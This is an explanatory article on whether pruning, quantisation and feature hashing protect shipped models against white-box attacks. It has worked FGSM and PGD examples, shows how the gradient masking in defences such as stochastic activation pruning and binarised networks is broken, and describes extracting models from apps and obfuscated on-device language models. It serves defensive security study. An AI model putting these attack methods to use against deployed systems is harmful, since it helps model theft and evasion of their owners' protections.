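# Pruning, quantisation and feature hashing as model obfuscation against white-box attacks

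## What a white-box attacker has, and what obfuscation tries to hide

Model obfuscation means building or storing a machine-learning model in a way that makes it harder for an outsider to understand or reuse, while the model still does its task. Pruning, quantisation and feature hashing are meant to make a model smaller, so that it fits on a phone or answers faster. People sometimes propose them as obfuscation too, on the reasoning that a smaller model gives an attacker less to read. Whether they work for this depends on what the attacker has, what the attacker wants, and how much of that the shrinking removes.

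A trained model consists of a structure and a set of weights. The structure is the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output, such as multiplying by a table of numbers, adding other numbers, and setting negative values to zero. The weights are the numbers in those tables, and training sets them. Anyone who has both the structure and the weights can run the model unobserved on any input, as often as they like, and read every intermediate value.

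Developers hand over both parts whenever they ship a model inside an app, a browser or a device. Doing so keeps the user's data on the device and returns answers without contacting a server, but it also puts the model file on hardware that somebody else owns. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) describes how easily an attacker can extract a model in TensorFlow Lite, a widely used format for phones. The model is usually a separate file in the app's installation package, so an attacker can download the app from a store, open the package with an off-the-shelf tool such as Apktool, and copy the file. The attacker can then use the format's schema to convert the file into readable text that shows the layers and weights. TensorFlow Lite leaves out the functions that compute gradients, which the strongest attacks rely on, but an attacker can get around this by copying the structure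 and weights into a format that has those functions.

Browsers now ship much larger models. According to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Chrome by default downloads Gemini Nano, the Google model behind its on-device AI features, to desktop computers as a 3 to 4 gigabyte file called weights.bin. Android Authority also reports that if the user deletes the file, Chrome downloads it again at the next start. Chrome checks for new versions whenever it starts, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome*, so an attacker can obtain a current copy of the model without breaking into anything.

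Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker can read the model's structure and weights and compute with them, and black-box when the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a white-box attacker as also knowing the training data. A model file on a phone does not normally include that data, but an attacker needs only the structure and weights to compute gradients.

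### Error, theft and training data

Some attackers want the model to make a mistake. They usually use an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, such as a road sign with a few black and white stickers that a classifier misreads. Others want the model itself, because training it cost money or because it embodies a trade secret. Still others want to learn about the training data. They can use membership inference to test whether a particular record was in it, or model inversion to try to reconstruct what the records looked like, which matters most for models trained on photographs of people or on medical files.

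Theft is often a step towards the other two. *Runtime conventional security threats*, part of the AI Exchange security guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), points out that an attacker can practise on a stolen copy. Rate limits, access controls and detectors may protect the real system, but the copy has none of these, so the attacker can test inputs on it until one works and only then attack the real system. OWASP's *Input threats* describes many attacks as "dramatically easier" for someone who can see the model's attributes.

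What obfuscation would have to hide depends on the attacker's aim. A thief who only wants to use the model can take the file and its software and run them without understanding either. An attacker after training data can often work from outputs alone. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes ideal obfuscation as leaving a white-box attacker with roughly black-box access. Even that would not stop membership inference and model inversion, which can exploit the model's input-output behaviour.

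Hiding the internals of a shipped model should therefore help most against adversarial examples, but research on on-device models has mostly focused on other threats. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences, published from 2019 to 2025. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks. Half of the defence papers dealt with theft, and the review found none that countered adversarial attacks.

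### How an attacker uses the gradient

The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong a model with weights θ is on an input x whose correct label is y. During training, the developer adjusts θ to reduce the loss. An attacker with a copy of the model instead holds θ fixed and adjusts x to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input feature increases. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, even for an image with 150,000 colour values.

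Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every feature moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Suppose a toy spam filter uses two features between 0 and 1, where x₁ measures how many links a message has and x₂ measures how well the recipient knows the sender. The filter computes a score z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 and labels the message spam if z is above zero. The probability of spam is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A spam message with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5 scores 1.8 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.3, which gives a spam probability of 57%, so the filter catches it.

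For a spam message, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its gradient at this point is −0.43 times the weights (3, −2), or about (−1.28, 0.85). The signs are minus and plus, so with ε = 0.1 the attacker lowers x₁ to 0.5 and raises x₂ to 0.6. The new score is 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the message gets through.

The attacker used only the signs of the two weights here. Someone who knew that links count against a message and a familiar sender counts in its favour, but didn't know the sizes of the weights, 3 and 2, would have written the same message. For a linear model, obfuscation that blurs the sizes of the weights but leaves their signs readable therefore still reveals everything FGSM needs from them.

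The score fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 × (3 + 2). That sum grows with the number of features, so changes too small to notice can add up across an image. On a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1. They concluded that neural networks are also vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, so the explanation looks doubtful, although the attack still works.

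Where a network does bend, the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to what happens further off. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore studied an iterated version, projected gradient descent or PGD, which takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

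Here xᵗ is the input after t steps and α is the step size. If a feature is more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. On the spam filter, with α = 0.04 and ε = 0.1, the attack runs as follows.

| | x₁ (links) | x₂ (known sender) | Score z | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 57% |
| After step 1 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 52% |
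| After step 2 | 0.52 | 0.58 | −0.10 | 48% |
| After step 3, with projection | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 45% |

The third step would have reached 0.48 and 0.62, but the projection cut it short. PGD ends exactly where FGSM did because the gradient of a linear model has the same signs everywhere. On deep networks, PGD is the stronger attack. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

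Their results also give a rough estimate of how much hiding the gradients could help. They trained one network to resist PGD on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs. It classified 46% of the images correctly under white-box attack and 64% under black-box attacks, which included transfer attacks (adversarial examples made on other models). Hiding the gradients perfectly would therefore have raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and the network would still have misclassified 36% of the images. These figures come from 2017 attacks on one network. Black-box attacks have since become more efficient, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

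### Compression as a disguise

Pruning shrinks a network by setting some weights to zero, usually the smallest, or by removing whole units. Quantisation stores the weights, and sometimes the activations (the intermediate values), as numbers with few bits. The usual motive, according to *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026), is a smaller model and less delay on edge devices such as phones. Feature hashing uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a name into a number, to assign each input feature to one of a limited set of slots.

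These methods might look like protection because pruning removes connections from a network, quantisation rounds its values, and feature hashing replaces feature names with numbered slots that several features may share. Rounding can also make the gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist, which is called gradient masking.

An attacker who wants the original, full-size network loses something when it is compressed, but the spammer in the example only needs to fool the compressed model, which is the one running. The device needs every surviving weight to run that model, so a copy taken from the device includes them all. Compression can also help someone who steals a model. *ComMark* (2025), a paper on watermarking models, treats pruning and quantisation as attacks because a thief can use them to try to remove the owner's mark.

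OWASP lists model obfuscation among its security controls and defines it as techniques that keep the stored model "complex and confusing" and reveal as little technical detail as possible, so that attackers who reach the storage find the model harder to extract and understand. That definition could be read to include compression, but OWASP's linked example, ModelObfuscator by Zhou and colleagues, does not rely on it. The tool disguises TensorFlow Lite files with methods such as random layer names and decoy layers. *OML* (2024) lists the same methods under AI model obfuscation. It describes them as a way to slow attackers down and says a dedicated team can be expected to break any of them eventually.

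### Kerckhoffs's principle and adaptive attacks

In cryptography, the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. It comes from the second of six rules for military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, which said that a cipher should not require secrecy and that it should be no problem if it fell into enemy hands. Claude Shannon put the principle as "the enemy knows the system". Only the key should need to be secret because it is short and its owner can replace it after a leak, whereas thousands of machines share the same design, and anyone who captures one can learn the design of them all.

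A compressed model on a phone fits this scheme badly because it has no equivalent of a key. The secret is the weights themselves, which are large and which the device has to read. An assessment of pruning, quantisation or hashing should therefore identify exactly what the method hides. It might hide the original weights, the layout of the network or the names of the features, or it might hide nothing that the attacker needs.

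If there is a secret, the next question is how hard it is to recover. A disguise that takes experts a month to undo may be worth having even though it will eventually be undone, but one that a free tool removes in an afternoon is worth much less. *DynaMO* (2024) describes an easily removed disguise, in which a developer writes false layer shapes into a model file. An attacker who watches real data pass through the network sees the true shapes, and TensorFlow Lite has an official function for doing this.

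A defence also needs to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. Such tests apply Shannon's maxim. A standard attack can fail merely because it relies on a gradient and gets zeros, so its failure is weak evidence that a slightly altered attack would fail too. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long record of researchers trusting such failures. One group circumvented 13 published defences with attacks fitted to each, and another had earlier bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. Google's developers ran adaptive attacks on their own language model for this reason, and they write in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that the aim was to "avoid security through obscurity".

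In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined schemes that scramble a language model's weights before the device's ordinary GPU uses them, and keep the means of unscrambling the results in a protected hardware enclave. These schemes have a key, and most change it often. The researchers found that scrambling left intact the directions of the columns in the weight matrices, which stay close to those of the public model the owner started from. Their attack, Collapse, used these directions and a small amount of task data to build high-quality copies of models protected by several published schemes. They also proposed a stronger scheme, against which Collapse did no better than a black-box attack would. They do not claim that this scheme is secure in general, because they had not tested it against an attack designed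 for it.

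## Pruning: removing weights

A trained network usually has many more weights than it needs. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work that removed over 90% of a network's connections without losing accuracy. An attacker who opens the file of such a network finds that most of the weights are zero. Pruning might remove information the attacker could use, or it might make the network harder to fool.

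### Magnitude pruning

The developer first chooses a sparsity, the share of weights to remove. Ideally, the developer would then find the set of weights whose removal raises the loss least, but there are far too many possible sets to try. The usual shortcut is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero on the assumption that they matter least.

A toy layer with four inputs and three units has twelve weights, and the developer wants to remove half of them. Six of the weights have absolute values of 0.2 or less and the other six have absolute values of 0.4 or more, so a threshold of 0.3 separates them. The mask M has a 1 wherever a weight's absolute value exceeds the threshold and a 0 elsewhere. The pruned weights are W′ = W ⊙ M, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

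| Unit | Weights W | Mask M | Pruned weights W′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.05 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0.4, 0 |
| 2 | −0.2, 0.7, 0.1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0.7, 0, −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.15, −0.05, −0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, −0.6, 0.8 |

The pruned layer gives slightly different outputs from the original, so the developer usually trains the network a little more to recover the lost accuracy. Each update has the form W′ ← W′ − η(∇L ⊙ M), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and η is the learning rate. Applying the mask M to the update keeps the removed weights at zero.

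Some developers prune all at once and others in rounds. Guo and colleagues removed a third of the remaining weights in each round, retraining between rounds, until fewer than 1% were left. The survey *Adversarial Pruning* by Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) cites comparisons that found little difference between the two approaches. Developers can also set one threshold for the whole network instead of one per layer, so layers with many large weights keep more of them.

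### What a reader of the file still sees

The example above shows scattered, or unstructured, pruning. The table keeps its shape, and the file contains either the zeros or a list of the surviving weights and their positions. Anyone who reads it learns the size of every layer, the value of every surviving weight and which connections the developer removed. They can't recover the six deleted values from the file, because a zero that used to be −0.1 looks the same as one that used to be 0.05. Retraining also changes the surviving weights, so the file no longer contains the original ones.

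Structured pruning removes whole units or, in image networks, whole filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture. A simple rule is to remove the unit whose weights have the smallest total absolute value. The totals in the toy layer are 1.45, 1.5 and 1.6, so the rule removes unit 1, even though it has the largest single weight in the table. The table in the file now has two rows, and the next layer loses the weights that read unit 1's output. The result looks like an ordinary small network, and someone reading the file cannot tell that the layer once had a third unit.

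Structured pruning therefore hides more of the original layout. It also gives the attacker a network that standard software can run at full speed, whereas the scattered zeros left by unstructured pruning bring little speedup without special hardware. Piras and colleagues note that unstructured pruning usually preserves more accuracy at the same sparsity.

### The gradient after pruning

Pruning does not stop an attacker from computing the gradient. The mask is fixed by the time the model ships, so backpropagation runs through W′ as it would through any other weights.

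Suppose the toy layer sets negative values to zero, and the network then computes a score z as the output of unit 1 plus that of unit 3, minus that of unit 2. The label depends on whether z is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2), the pruned units compute 0.65, 0.46 and −0.14. The layer sets −0.14 to zero, so z = 0.65 + 0 − 0.46 = 0.19.

Unit 3 is inactive, so the gradient of z with respect to the input is the first row of W′ minus the second, or (0.9, −0.7, 0.4, 0.5). This is the exact gradient of the model on the device. An attacker using FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves each input component by 0.1 against the sign of its gradient, which changes the input to (0.4, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1). The score drops to −0.06 and the label changes. PGD repeats the same calculation in smaller steps, so it also works without modification.

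The attacker doesn't need the deleted weights, and in this example they would hardly have changed the attack. The unpruned layer's gradient, (1.1, −0.8, 0.3, 0.55), has the same signs as the pruned layer's, and the same altered input lowers the unpruned layer's score from 0.17 to about −0.11.

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, tried magnitude pruning on an image classifier without retraining it. At low sparsity, the pruned network did about as well under attack as the original. They explained that an attacker can compute the sparse model's gradient, and that the attacker's changes to the image still pass through the remaining weights. At higher sparsity, accuracy fell quickly even on unaltered images.

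### Does sparsity itself bring robustness?

A pruned network could still be harder to fool for a reason unrelated to secrecy. Removing weights can reduce the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, so an attack with the same ε changes the score less. In the toy example, the same attack lowered the pruned score by 0.25 and the unpruned score by 0.275.

The local Lipschitz constant measures how fast a network's scores can change near a given input. Guo and colleagues proved that an upper limit on this constant falls on average as the share of zero weights rises. The proof assumes that the zeros are placed at random. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it should reduce the constant less than random deletion would.

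They then pruned small networks that read handwritten digits and deeper ones that classify the CIFAR10 photographs. Robustness rose with sparsity up to a point and then fell, sometimes before accuracy on unaltered images did. Two very sparse digit networks that they downloaded gave mixed results. The first, with 98% of its weights removed, had an accuracy of 38% under FGSM, compared with 27% for the unpruned version. But DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that will fool the network, needed a smaller change after pruning (1.11 instead of 1.39, measured as a distance between images). The second, with 99% of its weights removed, was worse on both measures, and its accuracy under FGSM fell from 79% to 68%. Guo and colleagues warned developers against "over-pruning".

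These results are from 2018, and the study did not use PGD. Its fixed-ε attacks were FGSM and a randomised version of it, which are weaker than a well-run iterated attack. Even so, the first network misclassified more than 60% of the altered images after the improvement.

More recent studies differ on the direction of the effect. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) examined controllers for simulated walking robots and proved that pruning steadily improves certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee about how much harm an attack can do. In the experiments, robustness rose whether or not the controllers had been trained against attacks. The gains lasted until about 40% sparsity on one robot, while another became much less robust beyond 50%. Such a guarantee can improve simply because the network reacts less to its input, so removing every weight would make a controller impossible to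 mislead but also unable to walk.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found the opposite for networks trained to be easy to prune by whole units. Such training makes a few units dominate the network. An attacker can then cause a large change inside the network by slightly changing the image in the direction those units respond to most. In image classifiers, accuracy under attack fell as the researchers increased the training pressure towards a few dominant units, with or without training on adversarial examples. This dominance also made it easier to find universal adversarial examples, which are single alterations that an attacker can prepare in advance and reuse on many images.

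They also pruned filters from one of these networks and from an ordinary one. The network trained for pruning kept its accuracy much better as they removed filters, but it never matched the unpruned ordinary network, either on unaltered images or under attack. Retraining after pruning restored accuracy on unaltered images better than it restored robustness.

Part of the disagreement may come from different uses of the word "robust". *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) learned which weights to remove from an ordinary image classifier to improve its accuracy on unfamiliar styles of picture. On one collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, removing 40% of the weights raised that accuracy from 85.7% to 87.8%. Pruning can evidently remove patterns that a network learned from its particular training pictures. But a change of style is not chosen to exploit the network's gradient, as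 a white-box attacker's changes often are, so higher accuracy on unfamiliar styles does not imply better resistance to attack.

### Pruning combined with adversarial training

Much of the research on robust pruned networks combines pruning with adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Adversarial training makes networks considerably more robust even without pruning, so it may account for all of the pruned networks' robustness.

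Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods for producing pruned, robust networks, nearly all of which use adversarial training. One exception uses normal training throughout, but the researchers could not get its code to work for their benchmark. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether pruning alone would help.

It does show what happens when developers prune a network that is already robust. The researchers tested 168 pruned models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes an improved PGD. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR10 images that ResNet18 networks classified correctly under attack with ε = 8/255. The five methods in the table all start from an adversarially trained network and remove scattered weights. They differ mainly in how they choose which weights to remove.

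| Method | Before pruning | 90% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 44.4 | 43.7 | 37.2 |
| HYDRA | 46.9 | 43.3 | 38.8 |
| HARP | 49.5 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| MAD | 43.5 | 41.1 | 29.3 |
| PwoA | 49.5 | 45.4 | 29.0 |

On the first network, all five methods lost robustness at 90% sparsity. On the second, VGG16, four did, and HYDRA gained about one point. The MAD figures need some caution because the researchers could not fully reproduce its published results. HARP held up well even with 99% of its weights removed, which makes it attractive for small devices, but it still lost four points. Piras and colleagues suggest that such losses occur because a robust network has to draw a more complicated boundary between classes, which is harder with fewer weights.

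Their benchmark also shows how much weak testing can overstate a method's robustness. The papers behind 17 of the 26 methods did not use AutoAttack. Where the researchers could compare published PGD results with their own at similar sparsities, the published figures were 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points too high. Simple magnitude pruning with a low-compute rule for dividing the zeros among the layers scored 42.2% at 90% sparsity, better than some of the elaborate methods.

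A later method, *S2AP* by Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), improves on HARP and HYDRA. Both score each weight by how much robustness depends on it and keep the weights with the highest scores. A tiny change in the scores can swap many weights in or out, so S2AP looks for scores that still work well after a small, deliberately harmful change. On ResNet18, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The best of those pruned networks, with 90% of its weights removed, classified 50.3% of the images correctly. S2AP uses adversarial training before and after pruning, so its results do not support pruning as a defence for an ordinary model.

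### Stochastic activation pruning

The pruning described so far produces one fixed network. In 2018, Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which keeps the weights and randomly drops some of the activations each time the network runs. The attacker therefore cannot know which version of the network will process the input.

SAP is more likely to keep large activations. It gives each activation hⱼ in a layer a probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|, then draws r times from the layer with replacement. An activation survives if SAP draws it at least once, which has probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. SAP divides each surviving activation by its qⱼ to compensate for the times when it would have been dropped.

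For example, with four draws and activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the largest has p = 0.4 and is kept 87% of the time. The smallest has p = 0.1 and is kept 34% of the time, and SAP then scales it up from 1 to about 2.9. This scaling keeps each activation's average value the same, so a developer can add SAP to a finished network without retraining it.

In the first experiment, an iterated attack that could change each colour value by 4 on a scale of 0 to 255 cut the accuracy of the unprotected CIFAR10 network from 89.8% to 31.0%. With SAP, accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 76.7%, even though the attacker averaged the gradient over ten random runs at each step. But adversarial examples made on the unprotected network cut the SAP network's accuracy to 50.8%. An attacker with access to the defence should do at least as well as one who ignores it, so the direct attack on SAP was clearly not making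 good use of that access.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined SAP and eight other defences newly published at a leading conference. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. To attack SAP, they averaged gradients over ten runs at each step, because the gradient from one run reflects whichever activations happened to survive, while the average over many runs gives a direction that works against the network as a whole. They reported that accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031, or about 8 on the scale of 0 to 255.

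In 2020 Dhillon, one of SAP's inventors, and Carlini, one of its attackers, published a correction to an important error in that result, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. SAP is supposed to average its predictions over many runs, but the attackers' version did not. To match the published accuracy on unaltered images, the attackers drew twice as many activations as the inventors recommended, which left less randomness to overcome. Against a correct version, averaging the gradients mostly failed. Even after 10,000 steps, the attack made the network give a chosen wrong label less than half the time.

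Dhillon and Carlini then investigated the earlier warning sign. Adversarial examples generated on the unprotected network made SAP output the chosen label 70% of the time, so the unprotected network's gradients were evidently a better guide than SAP's own. The two researchers therefore ran the input forward through SAP, with its random dropping, but computed the gradient backward as if SAP were not there. This applies the backward pass differentiable approximation, a technique from the 2018 paper that computes the gradient after replacing a part of the network that gives poor gradients with a similar part that gives useful ones. The attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

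SAP did fail, but to a different attack from the one first credited with breaking it. The successful attack needed only the original weights, which SAP leaves in the file. Ordinary weight pruning is even easier to attack because its mask never changes, so the attacker has no randomness to average out or work around.

### Are sparse networks harder to read?

Using pruning as obfuscation also assumes that a reader can learn less from a network with fewer weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested nearly the opposite idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, making small language models sparse in order to understand them better. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

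The researchers trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, looked for the circuit, the smallest set of units and connections that could do the task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, chooses the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. One of its units detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the place where the text ends. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each.

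*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights. It found that a person can state and check the meaning of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers, far more than in ordinary models.

These models were sparse throughout most of their training, unlike a model that a developer prunes afterwards. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in every table to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. With so few connections, the model had little room to spread one concept over many units. A developer who prunes a finished network starts with weights that were learned without this limit, and the remaining ones may still be just as tangled. Both studies compared models trained sparse with ordinary dense ones, so it remains uncertain how legible a conventionally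 pruned phone model is. Sparse training is also an impractical way to shrink a model, since Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than an ordinary one of similar ability.

Their work does show how an attacker could use a legible network. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that stray brackets would raise the average, and they fooled the model by putting some in a comment before the list. They also predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. They worked out both attacks from the circuit, without following a gradient. The long lists also fooled ordinary dense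 models of similar ability.

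## Quantisation: rounding weights and activations

Unlike pruning, quantisation keeps all the weights, but it stores each one with fewer than the usual 32 bits. Eight bits per weight is common on phones and cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. Some researchers have used a single bit, which gives a binarised network, whose weights can only be −1 or +1. From 2017 on, several studies reported that white-box attacks did badly against heavily quantised networks, and other researchers took some years to work out why.

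### Storing a weight in 8 bits

The usual formula, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, give in a general form, turns a weight w into a whole number q:

q = clip(round(w / S) + Z, 0, 255)

The scale S is the size of one rounding step. The zero point Z is the whole number that stands for a weight of zero. Eight bits can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the clip function replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 255 with 255. To use the weight, the device reverses the formula and computes S × (q − Z).

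With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 128, a weight of 0.337 becomes 145, because 0.337 / 0.02 = 16.85, which rounds to 17, and 17 + 128 = 145. The device reads this back as 0.02 × (145 − 128) = 0.34. With these settings, any weight between −2.56 and 2.54 comes back within 0.01 of its original value. A weight of 3 would need the number 278, which the formula clips to 255, so the weight comes back as 2.54.

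The file must include the scale and zero point because the device needs them to convert the stored integers back to weights, and an attacker can use them to do the same. Someone who finds 145 learns that the original weight was between 0.33 and 0.35. The exact value is lost, but as with pruning, an attacker who wants to fool the network on the phone does not need it, because that network computes with 0.34.

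### Why rounded activations are different

Some developers round only the weights, and others also round the activations. This choice matters a good deal to an attacker who relies on gradients.

Weights stay fixed while the attacker varies the input. If rounding a weight changes a unit's output from 0.337x to 0.34x, its slope with respect to x changes from 0.337 to 0.34. The output still changes smoothly with x, so backpropagation works as usual.

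The software that runs a quantised model may still not supply gradients. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) wanted gradients from a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, but the integer routines that run it do not provide them. They rounded the original model's weights in the same way, stored the results as ordinary numbers and checked that every weight exactly matched the 4-bit model's. Ordinary backpropagation then worked on this copy.

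Activations depend on the input, so rounding them turns a smooth function of the input into a step function. Suppose the device rounds the activation 0.34x to the nearest 0.1. At x = 0.5 the activation is 0.17, and at x = 0.51 it is 0.1734, both of which round to 0.2. The slope is zero there, as it is everywhere except at the edges of the steps, where it is undefined. FGSM moves the input according to the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, so it returns the input unchanged. But rounding has not made the unit harder to disturb, since lowering x from 0.5 to 0.4 brings the activation to 0.136, which rounds to 0.1 and halves the output.

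### The straight-through estimator

Developers face the same obstacle, because training also needs gradients. A rounding step makes the gradient zero during backpropagation, so the layers before it are not updated.

The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. The forward pass rounds values, but the backward pass treats rounding as if it left them unchanged, giving it a slope of 1. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) adds that the estimator instead blocks the gradient for clipped values. Developers who train rounded weights this way also keep a full-precision copy to accumulate small updates that rounding would otherwise erase.

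An attacker can apply the same estimator to the input, which gives a slope of 0.34 instead of zero in the example above. The attacker now knows to reduce x to lower the output, and FGSM with ε = 0.1 finds the drop from 0.2 to 0.1.

The estimator is only an approximation, and *StableQAT* (2026) describes how the mismatch between its assumed slope and the real staircase makes training noisy and biased, especially at very low bit widths. An attacker faces the same mismatch. Athalye and colleagues treated the estimator as the simplest case of backward pass differentiable approximation, their technique for getting past operations that have no useful gradient. They found that the slightly wrong gradients were good enough, over many steps, to produce an adversarial example. So if a developer managed to train a network through its own rounding, an attacker can expect to get useful gradients from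 it.

### Recognising gradient masking

Rounding activations produces a step function, which is one obvious cause of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them. A model with masked gradients can do very well in a standard white-box test, so evaluators need a way to tell masking from robustness.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
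- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the input.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- Raising the limit on the changes does not raise the success rate.

The second sign is the most telling because access to the weights never puts an attacker at a disadvantage. If the model is more accurate under a white-box attack than under a black-box attack, the white-box attack was poor.

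The absence of these signs proves much less than their presence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences mask their gradients without showing all the signs.

### The first claims for binarised networks

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, proposed that extreme quantisation makes networks more robust, as well as faster and smaller. They trained networks to read handwritten digits and binarised the weights and activations of the hidden layers. Under a white-box FGSM attack with ε = 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1, their largest binarised network classified 78% of the digits correctly, compared with 17% for the full-precision network of the same size.

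Their black-box test gave the opposite ranking. They trained a small surrogate model to imitate each network, made adversarial examples on the surrogate, and passed them to the target. At the same ε, the binarised network was 39% accurate and the full-precision network 73%. The binarised network was twice as accurate against an attacker who had its weights as against one who did not.

Galloway and colleagues noticed this themselves and suspected two kinds of masking, one from the abrupt jumps that rounding produces and the other from the size of the numbers. Weights of −1 and +1 are large for a neural network, and the output scores of one binarised network were about four times as large as normal. The last step of a classifier, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities, and large scores push the winning probability so close to 1 that the loss hardly changes when the input does. When the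 researchers added a small learned multiplier to shrink the numbers inside the network, its accuracy under white-box FGSM fell to 16%, no better than at full precision.

They had more confidence in a randomised version, which resampled the weights of one layer on every run. After 1,000 steps of a strong iterated attack by Carlini and Wagner, one such network still classified 38% of the digits correctly, while the full-precision networks had dropped to zero much earlier. But the network changed slightly at each step of the attack, as also happened in early attacks on stochastic activation pruning, so this result is weak evidence of robustness.

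### Gradient inhibition

In 2018, Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems*, proposed enlarging the weights on purpose. They had been studying networks compressed by hashing, whose weights grew larger during training, and had found them somewhat harder to attack. Their defence, gradient inhibition, changes each weight in a finished layer, preferably the last one:

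w ← w + τ · sign(w)

With τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.15 and a weight of −0.05 becomes −0.15. On handwritten digits, this cut the average success rate of attacks from 87.99% to 4.77%. On the CIFAR10 photographs, with τ up to 0.5, the rate fell from 86.74% to 4.64%. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

The explanation Liu and colleagues gave amounts to gradient masking. Their formula for the gradient contains the difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer, and larger weights shrink that difference towards zero. They measured the gradients and found that most approached zero as τ rose. This explains why an attack that needs the gradient fails, but it doesn't explain why the altered images themselves should have become harder to find or less harmful.

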